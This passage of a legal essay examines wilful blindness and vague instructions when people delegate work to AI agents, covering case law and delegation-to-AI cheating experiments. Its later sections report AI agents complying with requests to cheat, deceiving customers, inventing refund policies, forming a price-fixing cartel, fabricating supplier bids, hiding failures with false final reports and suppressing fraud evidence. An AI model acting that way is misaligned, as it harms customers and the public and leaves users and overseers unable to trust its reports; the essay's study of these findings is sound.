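The same problem arose in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, where an expert's team no longer had a full record. The foundation is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven and hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of climate science, as an expert. Her assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used an AI model to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants had handed over. Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish treated this selection as part of her method and, on 18 May 2026, ordered the foundation to produce the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order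 as apparently the first federal decision of its kind, supported by little precedent.

Kaurov had not kept a complete log, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). Kelly Twigger explains on her podcast about electronic evidence that his team had used the model through a programming interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Such an interface does not usually give the user a saved chat history like ChatGPT's, so a programmer who wants one has to store it. The order allowed for missing records by letting the foundation sign a statement that it had searched diligently and found nothing more. The judge warned that sanctions could follow if the statement proved untrue, according to the law firm Dechert. The defendants had asked for sanctions, but he imposed none.

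E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the foundation objected that the order would force it to disclose prompts that don't exist, and that District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order in early June. He was still reviewing the order at the end of August, and the suspension remained in force. Whatever he decides, an expert who plans to rerun an agent's task for a court should save every prompt and output from the first run, because the provider may delete its copy within a month.

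## Wilful blindness when an agent does the work

Some records are missing because the person who would have read them did not want them. A deployer who switches off logging before a risky task can later say truthfully that she never saw the agent use a stolen password. Long before AI agents existed, many courts answered this excuse with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

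### A hidden compartment and a copied fryer

The leading American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger called Ray approached Jewell and a friend in a Tijuana bar, offered to sell them marijuana, then offered $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted. He told a drug enforcement officer that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he had checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat. He noticed a space at the back of the trunk, which held 110 pounds of marijuana, but did not investigate it.

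The offences required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine to four. The majority thought that deliberate ignorance was as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not completely certain of. They also worried that drug couriers would otherwise escape conviction by deliberately not looking.

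The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*. Under that rule, a person knows a fact if they are aware of "a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe it does not exist. The rule concerns only how strongly the person believed the fact, and does not require that they tried to avoid the truth.

In his dissent, Anthony Kennedy objected that Jewell's jury was told about avoidance but not about high probability. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may choose to carry it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent because he has no reason to suspect drugs. The price-list owner's "I don't need to know how" may be just as innocent, because it does not show that she suspected anything.

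In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires both a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying, and he did not find SEB's patent.

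The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. The judges could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". They rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", because a known risk may be small and an indifferent person makes no effort to stay ignorant. Although the case was civil, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court's standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

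A company that deploys agents could repeat Pentalpha's tactic by hiring a firm to test its agent's safety while withholding a file of complaints about stolen logins. A clean report from that firm would be weak evidence that the agent is safe, and withholding the file would suggest that the company suspected a problem and avoided confirming it.

### Canada and England

In *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a man broke into his former girlfriend's home at night with a butcher knife, and she agreed to sex to calm him down because she was afraid. The trial judge acquitted him of rape because he honestly believed that she had consented. But he knew that she had complained to the police about a similar incident, so he had good reason to ask himself whether she was only frightened. An appeal court convicted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction, holding that a defendant cannot preserve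 an honest belief by being wilfully blind.

American law is more generous to defendants on this point. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs in the car. An owner who has convinced herself that her agent found a lawful source therefore seems safer in California than in Canada.

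Canadian courts have also applied wilful blindness to what somebody else is about to do. York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010) describes how Michael Briscoe drove a 13-year-old girl and her killer to the golf course where she died. His statements to the police indicated that he had not wanted to know what the killer had planned. The trial judge acquitted him without considering wilful blindness, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that he should face a new trial. The Court described the doctrine as involving "an active decision not to inquire" rather than a mere failure to do so, in a passage quoted by O'Connell (2017) in *Sentencing*.

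English civil lawyers speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who supposedly held a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw. In *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), a ship caught fire and its insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence. The argument failed in the House of Lords because there was no finding that the owners suspected him of any incompetence, let alone the kind that mattered. Lord Clyde added that blind-eye knowledge requires "a conscious reason for blinding the eye".

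Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) sets out the resulting two-stage test. The person must have a firmly grounded suspicion that certain facts exist, and must consciously decide not to take any step to confirm them. Negligently failing to investigate is not enough. English criminal law is similar. In 1986 the House of Lords accepted that a court may infer knowledge if a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious, or did not ask because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed.

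The doctrine could also help the rival sue. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), the UK Supreme Court now holds people liable for procuring another's civil wrong only if they knew the essential facts that made it wrongful, and turning a blind eye to those facts counts as knowing them.

All these versions require more than recklessness or negligence. Suppose the owner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her agent is using a stolen password, and lets it carry on. She may be reckless, but she has not tried to avoid finding out. If she never thinks about passwords, she is negligent at most. She is wilfully blind if she thinks the agent is very probably using a stolen password and makes sure that nobody tells her.

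### What the deployer must have suspected

Knowing from the news that AI agents sometimes break rules is different from believing that this agent is very probably using a stolen password for this task. Similarly, a shipowner can know that some masters are incompetent without suspecting a particular one. A warning in the seller's manual that the agent "may use credentials it finds" is better evidence of such a belief, but "may" could describe something that happens once in 10,000 tasks. Even an owner who had seen the agent log in with credentials it found in 30 of 100 test runs would know only of a serious risk, which is less than a high probability.

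A specific warning names the agent, the conduct and preferably the target. Just Security gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building in California. Before the attack, the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and people had advised her to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. Knoller knew what her dogs were like, so she was not wilfully blind, but her case shows how detailed a warning can be. Just Security argues that an AI developer would risk criminal liability for harm it did not intend only if it had received similarly direct and repeated warnings and rejected feasible safeguards.

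Matthew Galeotti, who was running the Justice Department's Criminal Division in August 2025, similarly said that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was talking about digital assets, but he also called the law "technology neutral", so an AI company's lawyer would quote him. His remarks are less useful to a deployer who has been warned about her own agent, because the issue is then her own use of it, not a stranger's.

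According to the comments to the *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02(7) applies to existing facts but not to the results of the defendant's conduct, which are still in the future when she acts. When the owner sent her two sentences at 09:02, the portal was already closed to outsiders, but the break-in did not happen until 09:34. For a future result, the Code's usual test of practical certainty applies, and a high probability is not enough.

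Because of this limit, the doctrine fits a single errand poorly and a standing task much better. If an agent has saved a customer's password and uses it every Friday, that arrangement is an existing fact that the owner can suspect, check or avoid checking. A prosecutor could compare that arrangement with the plan in Briscoe's case, which existed before anyone reached the golf course.

### Not looking, and making sure not to see

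A deployer can remain ignorant of what an agent does in several ways, and there is an ordinary business reason for each of them.

| What the deployer does | Ordinary business reason | Avoidance or passivity |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off logging | Storage costs money, and logs contain private data | An act of avoidance if it follows a suspicion |
| Tells the agent to report only results | Long reports waste time | An act, but a weak sign of avoidance unless she suspects what the report would contain |
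| Approves everything automatically | Constant requests interrupt work | An act that gives up control more than knowledge |
| Ignores alerts | Most alerts are false alarms | Passivity, unless she decides not to open one because of what she expects to find |
| Never looks | The agent is supposed to save her the work | Passivity |

Switching off logging is the most serious of these because nobody can look later, even if they change their mind. But a deployer who did it for every task in January, when she set up the agent, was not avoiding a suspicion that she first had in June. It looks much worse if she turns logging off for one task, an hour after a colleague asks where the prices come from, and turns it back on afterwards. (If she expects an investigation, destroying or falsifying records can also be a separate crime.)

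An order to report only results usually leaves the detailed log intact, so the deployer can still find out what happened. Automatic approval also leaves the log intact, although it removes the requests that might have told her about a stolen password. A very large share of users approve in advance, and very few of them can be trying to avoid learning of a crime. A narrower setting would be more suspicious. If she still approves payments herself but tells the software never to ask her about logins, she has chosen not to be told about logins in particular.

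A deployer's failure to look at what her agent does is hardest to distinguish from deliberate avoidance when she has set things up so that she never needs to look. Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell* mentions a classic example, the innkeeper who believes that guests are gambling in his back room and deliberately arranges not to go in. An innkeeper who stays out because he is busy at the bar behaves the same way. The two differ in what they believe about the room, so a court must decide what the innkeeper suspected before it can classify his conduct.

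Ignored alerts may produce different results in different countries. In Canada and England, a conscious decision not to ask can be enough for wilful blindness. The American test requires "deliberate actions", which seems to exclude a person who leaves a message unopened. But some American courts had accepted less before 2011. One appeals court, cited in *Global-Tech*, found ignorance deliberate when a defendant with notice of likely crime "intentionally failed to investigate". Pentalpha's most damaging act was also an omission, withholding information from a lawyer. An American prosecutor could therefore argue that deciding to leave an alert unopened is a deliberate action, though one unopened message would be weak evidence of any decision.

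A business reason does not automatically defeat the charge. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), another case about drugs in a car, the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to give herself a defence. But it added that the trial judge could have told the jurors that Heredia had not acted deliberately if she failed to investigate because of safety concerns. A deployer who turned off logging to save $200 a month could similarly argue that she did not mean to avoid the truth, and offer a storage bill as evidence. Lord Clyde's requirement of a conscious reason for blinding the eye should help her even more in England.

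### The price list in three versions

Suppose the owner changes her order to "Get me our rival's price list every Friday. I don't need to know how." The agent saves the customer's password and uses it each week. She is charged over the second Friday's login.

*No warning.* The list arrives, and nothing suggests that it came from behind a login. She is not wilfully blind, because she has no suspicion to avoid confirming. A 2025 Mondaq article reaches the same conclusion about a struggling hospital whose billing agent is told to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months the agent begins inflating its bills to the government. The article argues that the people at the hospital are negligent at worst, which is not enough for health care fraud. That seems right for the first inflated bills. It would be less convincing a year later if receipts had risen by 40 per cent with the same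 number of patients, and the finance director had told the staff not to ask why.

*One ignored alert.* On the Monday after the first login, the seller's software emails the owner: "Your agent appears to be using another person's account on this portal. Review activity." She does nothing, and the agent logs in again on Friday. If she never opened the email, the prosecution can't prove that she suspected anything. If she opened it for a minute, she had a specific warning about this agent and this portal, and she may well have been reckless. Wilful blindness is still doubtful, particularly in the United States, because she may have meant to deal with it later and forgotten. If her other emails show that she ignored 50 alerts about everything from storage limits to spelling, she probably ignored this one out of habit.

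*An alert, then an order to stop sending alerts.* The owner opens the same email and two minutes later writes to the agent, "Stop sending me these alerts. I only want the prices." This is the strongest case for wilful blindness, because the warning gave her reason to believe that the agent was using somebody else's account, and her order ensured that she would hear no more about it. The argument applies only to what happened afterwards, since the first login came before the warning.

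She could still have a defence. If the last three alerts had flagged accounts that really were hers, she may have believed this one was wrong too. Under the American rule, that belief would protect her if the jury thought she genuinely held it, however foolish it was. Her case would be stronger if she had turned off alerts for every task rather than only for this one.

The computer-misuse offences also require an intention to gain access, which wilful blindness cannot supply because it substitutes only for knowledge. But once a jury treats her as knowing that the agent uses the customer's account every Friday, it could still infer that she intended the next login, because leaving the agent running makes another login close to certain. The same evidence might prove that she actually knew, and the prosecution would then not need to rely on wilful blindness.

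### When some of ten thousand agents will offend

A company that runs many agents may be certain that some of them will break the law without knowing which. Suppose a seller's agents perform 10,000 tasks a month, and each task has a 0.3 per cent chance of involving a stolen password. The seller should expect about 30 break-ins a month. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a month with none is 0.997 to the power of 10,000, which is less than one in a trillion. But the agent on a randomly chosen task almost certainly did not use a stolen password.

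So the seller is practically certain that break-ins will happen, but doesn't believe that any particular break-in is highly probable. Which of these matters depends on what the prosecution must prove. A person who throws a bomb into a crowd knows that it will kill, and being unable to name the victims is no defence. But the builder of a large bridge may be practically certain that an accident will kill some worker, and nobody would call that a knowing killing. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), distinguishes this kind of statistical knowledge from knowledge about an individual case. The builder has a good reason to build and takes precautions, but a court would have to explain why those facts change what he knows. They seem more relevant to recklessness, which concerns whether he took an unjustified risk.

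In *R. v. Jorgensen* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada acquitted Randy Jorgensen, the owner of an adult video store, of "knowingly" selling obscene material. Undercover police had bought eight tapes from the store, and the trial judge found three of them obscene because some scenes combined explicit sex with violence. Jorgensen knew that he sold sex films, but a conviction required him to know of the specific acts that made each film obscene, and there was no evidence that he did. The Court added that he did not need to have watched the films. Deliberately choosing not to find out, when he had reason to inquire further, could have been enough.

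A seller can move from statistical to specific knowledge by sorting its data. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 tasks are requests for information that only account holders can see, and 24 of the 30 break-ins occur during those 40 tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information behind a login | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,960 | 6 | 0.06% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

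A seller that has read this table can no longer claim to have no idea which tasks are dangerous. Courts have not fixed a percentage for "high probability", but 60 per cent supports that finding far better than 0.3 per cent. The next 40 tasks have not started, so a court that followed the Code's comment would require practical certainty about any one of them, but it could apply the ordinary rule to tasks already under way.

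The harder case is a seller that never makes the table. If nobody thought of it, the seller has been careless. But suppose an analyst offers to sort the break-ins by type of task, and a manager who expects the result replies, "Let's not have that in writing." The manager has done much what Pentalpha did with its lawyer, although a suspicion about a category of tasks is still less specific than a suspicion about one of them. (Whether the manager's state of mind counts as the company's is a separate question.)

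### Does avoiding knowledge amount to having it?

Thirty-five years after dissenting in *Jewell*, Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented alone in *Global-Tech*. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, because a person can think something is highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid evidence. But the majority in *Jewell* had argued that some couriers really don't know what they are carrying, so without the doctrine a jury could convict them only by mistake or by ignoring the law.

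Kennedy cited a 1994 article by Douglas Husak and Craig Callender that makes a more basic objection. Even if wilfully blind people deserve as much blame as those who know, they argue, a statute that punishes people who "know" does not cover them. A court that convicts them anyway is extending the crime by analogy, and extending crimes is the legislature's job. This is a strong argument against calling wilful blindness a *substitute* for knowledge. It has less force against the Model Penal Code, because a legislature can enact the Code's definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability.

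In *Wilful Ignorance and Criminal Culpability* (1992), Robin Charlow had already examined how much blame the wilfully ignorant deserve. Kennedy doubted that they always deserve as much as people who act knowingly. He compared a defence lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying. The second lawyer may have a respectable reason, since a client who fears awkward questions may not speak freely. According to O'Connell, Canadian courts do not generally give the wilfully blind lighter sentences.

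David Luban, another scholar whom Kennedy cited, divides wilfully blind people into foxes and ostriches. A fox keeps himself ignorant to have an excuse, and would act the same way if he knew the truth. An ostrich avoids the truth because she might have to stop if she learned it. The fox seems at least as bad as someone who acts knowingly, while the ostrich may be somewhat better.

Alexander Sarch takes a middle position in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), arguing that wilful ignorance should substitute for knowledge only when the defendant is as culpable as she would have been if she had known. That depends partly on how serious her failure to find out was. A deployer who mutes alerts about stolen passwords because the alerts annoy her has failed the people whose passwords were stolen. A manager's failure is less serious if she suspects an employee's agent but doesn't open its log because company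 rules protect the employee's privacy, especially if she reports her suspicion to someone who is allowed to open it.

Agents can leave unusually good evidence of whether their owner is a fox or an ostrich. If the price-list owner once received an unavoidable message that her agent had used a stolen password, her response shows what she does when she knows. If she cancelled that task at once, she was probably an ostrich when she muted the next alert, but if she asked for the remaining files, she was probably a fox. The two-part test in *Global-Tech* does not distinguish between them, so a jury could convict both, though a judge might reasonably sentence the fox more harshly.

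## Do people leave goals vague to avoid blame?

Someone who mutes an alert avoids learning what her agent has done. She could also protect herself earlier by giving the agent an underspecified goal, such as "Get me our rival's price list by Friday," which states the result she wants but not which means are acceptable. If the agent breaks the law to get the list, she can say she never asked it to. People may word instructions this way to avoid blame, but they may also do it because spelling out the acceptable means takes time, and they use an agent to save time.

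### Excuses in the laboratory

Economists have studied how people make excuses in advance. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When participants knew all the amounts, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, they could see which option paid them $6 but not which was better for the stranger. They could click a button to find out for free, and 44 per cent chose not to. Among participants in this version whose $6 did come at the stranger's expense, only 38 per cent chose the equal split.

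The groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, reported in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. If participants stay ignorant even when the experimenters can't link them to their choices, the excuse is probably at least partly for their own benefit.

People also behave more selfishly when they share responsibility. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which two people made the choice and the stranger lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each was then much more likely to take the $6. The price-list owner and the company that sold her the agent are in a similar position, because a break-in requires both her choice of target and the seller's software.

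Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, let participants either decide themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hire another participant to decide. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who hired agents tended to pick the ones who gave least, so they could get a selfish result without asking for it.

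Delegating a decision can also reduce the delegator's punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player choose between 5 points for each of four players and an unfair split of 9, 9, 1 and 1, or hand the decision to the other player who would gain from the unfair split. A player who had lost out could then pay to punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair split, that player received most of the punishment and the delegator largely escaped it. An AI agent can't be punished in its user's place, so a jury that wants to hold somebody responsible may be less forgiving of the user.

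### Ten die rolls and a dial

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more through a machine when they don't have to tell it how to cheat. The paper reports 13 experiments. They had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

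In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned the number reported for each roll in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
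|---|---|---|
| Own report | Typed in the ten results | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Turned a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The possible gain from cheating was about the same in each condition, and nobody faced a penalty. The main difference was how plainly participants had to express the lie. Someone writing rules had to enter "if the die shows 1, report 6", while someone using the dial only had to turn it towards profit.

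The dial result, in which over 84 per cent of participants cheated, probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so someone turning the dial at random would have had an 86 per cent chance of being counted as a cheat. Between a third and a half of those who cheated chose "maximize profit", compared with the one in six expected by chance, so participants were not choosing at random. But some who chose a middle setting may have seen it as a reasonable compromise and not as a lie. The training-data result is more convincing. Those participants saw examples of false reports before choosing, and when the researchers asked a separate group what each dataset would teach the machine, most answered correctly. Half the participants still cheated, about twice the share who did so through explicit rules.

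In a second study, 801 participants could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. The researchers also expected people to seek out the methods that made cheating easier to deny, which would have meant more delegation with the dial than with the rules. The rates were instead similar, with about 53 per cent delegating when offered the rules, 51 per cent when offered the training data and 50 per cent when offered the dial. Those who delegated cheated at about the same rates as in the first study.

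A vague method of instruction made people more willing to cheat, but there is no sign that they chose to delegate because the method was vague. The test was limited, since the stakes were 25 cents and participants could not choose between the dial and the rules. Still, it is the closest this research comes to testing whether people leave goals vague on purpose, and it produced no evidence that they do.

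### Asking in ordinary language

The price-list owner wrote instructions in sentences instead of setting a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot, then stated what they had wanted each to report. By their own account, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They could have written something as vague as the dial, such as "do whatever pays best", but requests for cheating were far less common than with the dial. They asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

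Independent readers of the same instructions classified 40 per cent as dishonest. Most of the difference came from instructions that seemed to ask for a little cheating. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted. The readers may also have mistaken clumsy wording for a hint, and jurors reading a defendant's prompt could make the same mistake.

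The researchers recruited 975 people as agents and paid them more if they reported what the instructor had wanted. The human and machine agents differed most in how they responded to openly dishonest requests, such as "please cheat for the maximum". According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 42 per cent of the human agents complied fully with such requests, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4.

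In a fourth study, Köbis and colleagues replaced the die with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then instructed an agent to declare their income, knowing that 35 per cent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85 per cent, a small but real difference. When told to declare nothing, GPT-4 obeyed 61 per cent of the time and human agents 26 per cent. Both were equally likely to declare everything (35 per cent), but another 39 per cent of the humans declared part of the income, which GPT-4 rarely did.

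Purcell, Köbis and two colleagues found a clearer difference between what people ask of humans and what they ask of AI. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (2026), 600 people told a human or one of three language models how much to prioritize profit over accuracy, when false reports could cost a charity money. Participants made more unethical requests of the AI agents, and delegating to AI did more harm overall. This supports the earlier work, but two of the researchers worked on both, so the findings are not fully independent.

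Purcell and colleagues also let 300 observers pay to report an instruction. Reporting it took away the instructor's gain and gave it to the charity. Observers reported the more unethical requests more often, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. So they did not excuse people for using AI, at least when they could see the instruction.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would stop the models from cheating. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent. They then added one of three messages to the system prompt or the end of the user's request: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, or a statement that the model was "not permitted" to misreport it. GPT-4 was usually honest after any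 of them. The other three models still usually cheated unless the explicit prohibition came at the end of the user's request.

In the price-list case, this suggests that the seller's general order to obey the law would have been less effective than a sentence from the owner such as "You are not permitted to use anybody else's login." She could have written that sentence with almost no effort, but she might not have known how much it would help. The evidence also comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

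### What newer agents do with a vague goal

An employee who hears "I don't need to know how" may refuse, ask what it means or report the conversation to the police. An agent that carries out the task without question would suit a person who wants a crime committed without having to ask for it. The compliance figures do not show how often agents would do this, because they measure responses to explicit requests to cheat. Experiments on more recent agents provide more relevant evidence.

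The Harvard Gazette article *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business settings. They put 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each model started with $500 and some crisps and drinks, and had to maximise profit. Nobody told the models to cheat or forbade it.

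Many of the agents cheated, telling customers that defects were normal product variation and inventing company policies to avoid paying refunds. When four agents ran competing machines and could email each other, some agreed to fix prices, and three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. The agents also paid for their own computing time, so thinking about a refund cost them money. In their reasoning logs, some moved from weighing each request to dismissing most of them, often without looking at them.

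Newer models still do this. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers in a competitive version of the simulation, which it finished with a record average of $11,182.

These results make deliberate vagueness more plausible, because a person who wants fraud may get it by asking only for profit. They also make vagueness weaker evidence of guilt, because an honest shopkeeper could give an agent an ordinary business goal, as the researchers did, and end up with a log that shows it lying repeatedly. When Soltes said the misconduct "was not an accident", he was talking about the agents.

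An agent may even deceive the user it works for with a false final report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents harmless tasks and disrupted the tools or files they needed. All 11 were prone to hiding failures or reporting work they had not done.

Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario where protecting a company's profits meant suppressing evidence of fraud and harm. Most suppressed it, but some resisted strongly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes frontier models assisting fraud in test scenarios. How likely a vague order is to get a crime committed therefore depends on the model, and a defendant may have known very little about the one she used.

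### When a vague order pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a calculating person might prefer to be vague. Suppose she values a wrong, such as the theft of a price list, at 100 and a conviction at −500. If she orders the theft explicitly, the agent always commits it and a court convicts her 30 per cent of the time. If she sets a vague goal, the agent commits the theft 40 per cent of the time, and a court convicts her in 5 per cent of all cases. On average, she loses 50 by ordering the theft and gains 15 by setting a vague goal.

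| Her choice | Expected gain | Expected cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit order | 1.00 × 100 = 100 | 0.30 × 500 = 150 | −50 |
| Vague goal | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 0.05 × 500 = 25 | +15 |
| Vague goal, if courts punished the resulting wrongs as readily as ordered ones | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 0.12 × 500 = 60 | −20 |

The 12 per cent in the last row is 30 per cent of the 40 per cent of cases in which the wrong occurs. On average, the explicit order leaves her worse off and the vague goal leaves her better off, although the vague goal produces the wrong less than half as often. A conviction harms her five times as much as the wrong benefits her, so either instruction benefits her overall only if courts convict for fewer than one wrong in five. They convict for three in ten wrongs that follow an explicit order, but only one in eight that follow a vague goal. A rule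 that made her liable whatever she intended could remove that advantage.

The strategy becomes more profitable as agents get better at finding illegal routes. If the agent committed the wrong 80 per cent of the time and courts still convicted for one in eight of those wrongs, the payoff would double to 30. But the strategy works best if the agent offends often, though not so reliably that its user has to expect it. Someone who knows that her agent will almost certainly break in can no longer say she merely left the method open, because the law may treat that foresight as knowledge or intention.

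The model assumes that people weigh the chance of conviction, which few owners of small firms could estimate. It also can't explain the die-roll results. Participants risked no penalty, so anyone who cared only about money and punishment should have cheated as readily with rules as with the dial. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that spelling out a lie makes it harder to think of oneself as honest. That is plausible, but participants' answers to later questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern. If they are right, some people use vague instructions to avoid blaming themselves, without thinking about a court.

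### Strategy or habit

A prosecutor would seriously misuse the research by telling a jury that, because more than 84 per cent of people cheat when they only have to set a goal, the owner probably did too. In the die-roll task, people could earn more only through false reports, so turning the dial towards profit meant asking for them. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to maximise profit can hope to earn more honestly, through better suppliers and sensible prices.

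A vague order is weak evidence that its author wanted to avoid blame, because most orders are vague. Suppose 1,000 business owners ask agents to find their rivals' prices, and 20 of them hope for a break-in they can deny. If 90 per cent of those 20 leave the method open, they give 18 vague orders. If 80 per cent of the other 980 leave it open to save time, they give 784 more. The owners hoping for a break-in then account for only 18 of the 802 vague orders, or 2.2 per cent, which is barely more than their 2 per cent share of all the owners.

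People also leave gaps in goals by mistake. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent trained to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points and left out the goal of finishing the race because it seemed obvious. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets without finishing.

To separate strategy from habit, an investigator should look for choices that saved no effort.

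| What the owner did | Why saving effort explains it poorly | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a ban on borrowed logins after a warning about them | Leaving the ban in place was easier | She replaced the whole prompt with a newer version |
| Set a target she knew nobody could reach lawfully | There was no lawful work for the agent to do | She thought there might be a source she hadn't heard of |
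| Was precise about everything except the means | She had already taken the trouble to write a detailed order | She had firm views on the format and none on the source |
| Replied "use your judgement" when the agent asked whether it could use a customer's login | "No" would have been quicker | She was answering many questions at once |
| Chose an agent known for getting past logins | A better-known agent was just as easy to use | It was also the cheapest |

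The last row has some experimental support. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose agents based on their past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Like the people who hired agents in the sharing experiments, they could get what they wanted through their choice of agent. A court that read only the instruction would miss that choice, which is the most revealing decision.

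An unreachable target is strong evidence only if the owner knew it was unreachable. She might be able to get the rival's price list lawfully, from a customer who agrees to share it, or buy something similar from a market-research firm. If she had already tried both and failed, and then demanded the complete list within an hour, it would be hard to say what lawful method she had in mind. But executives regularly set unrealistic targets, often because they believe pressure produces results.

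Comparing an order with the person's other orders makes selective precision easier to judge. Suppose the owner had named the acceptable sources in 45 of the 50 research tasks she had sent her agent. If her price-list order specified a spreadsheet, 200 products and prices in dollars but named no source, she would have departed from her habit on the one point that mattered. The same order would show nothing if she had never named sources before.

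Even a good indicator of intent can leave a lot of doubt. Imagine that 6 of the 18 owners hoping for a break-in had dropped a prohibition after a warning, and that 8 of the 784 others had done so for innocent reasons. An owner who did this would have a 43 per cent chance of being one of the 18, up from 2.2 per cent. That would justify a close look at her other messages, but it is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

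On the original facts, the owner shows none of these signs. Her order was vague about everything except the deadline. She did say she didn't need to know how, which goes a little further than leaving the method open because it also turns down an explanation. That remark would matter more if she normally asked her agent for its sources.

### Outside the laboratory

People have used vague language with other people to avoid blame. In 1975 a committee led by Senator Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders and reported that "plausible denial" had led to euphemism and roundabout language, so that presidents and senior officials could deny knowing about an operation. The vagueness worked, and the committee found too little evidence to conclude that any president had authorised the plots against Fidel Castro.

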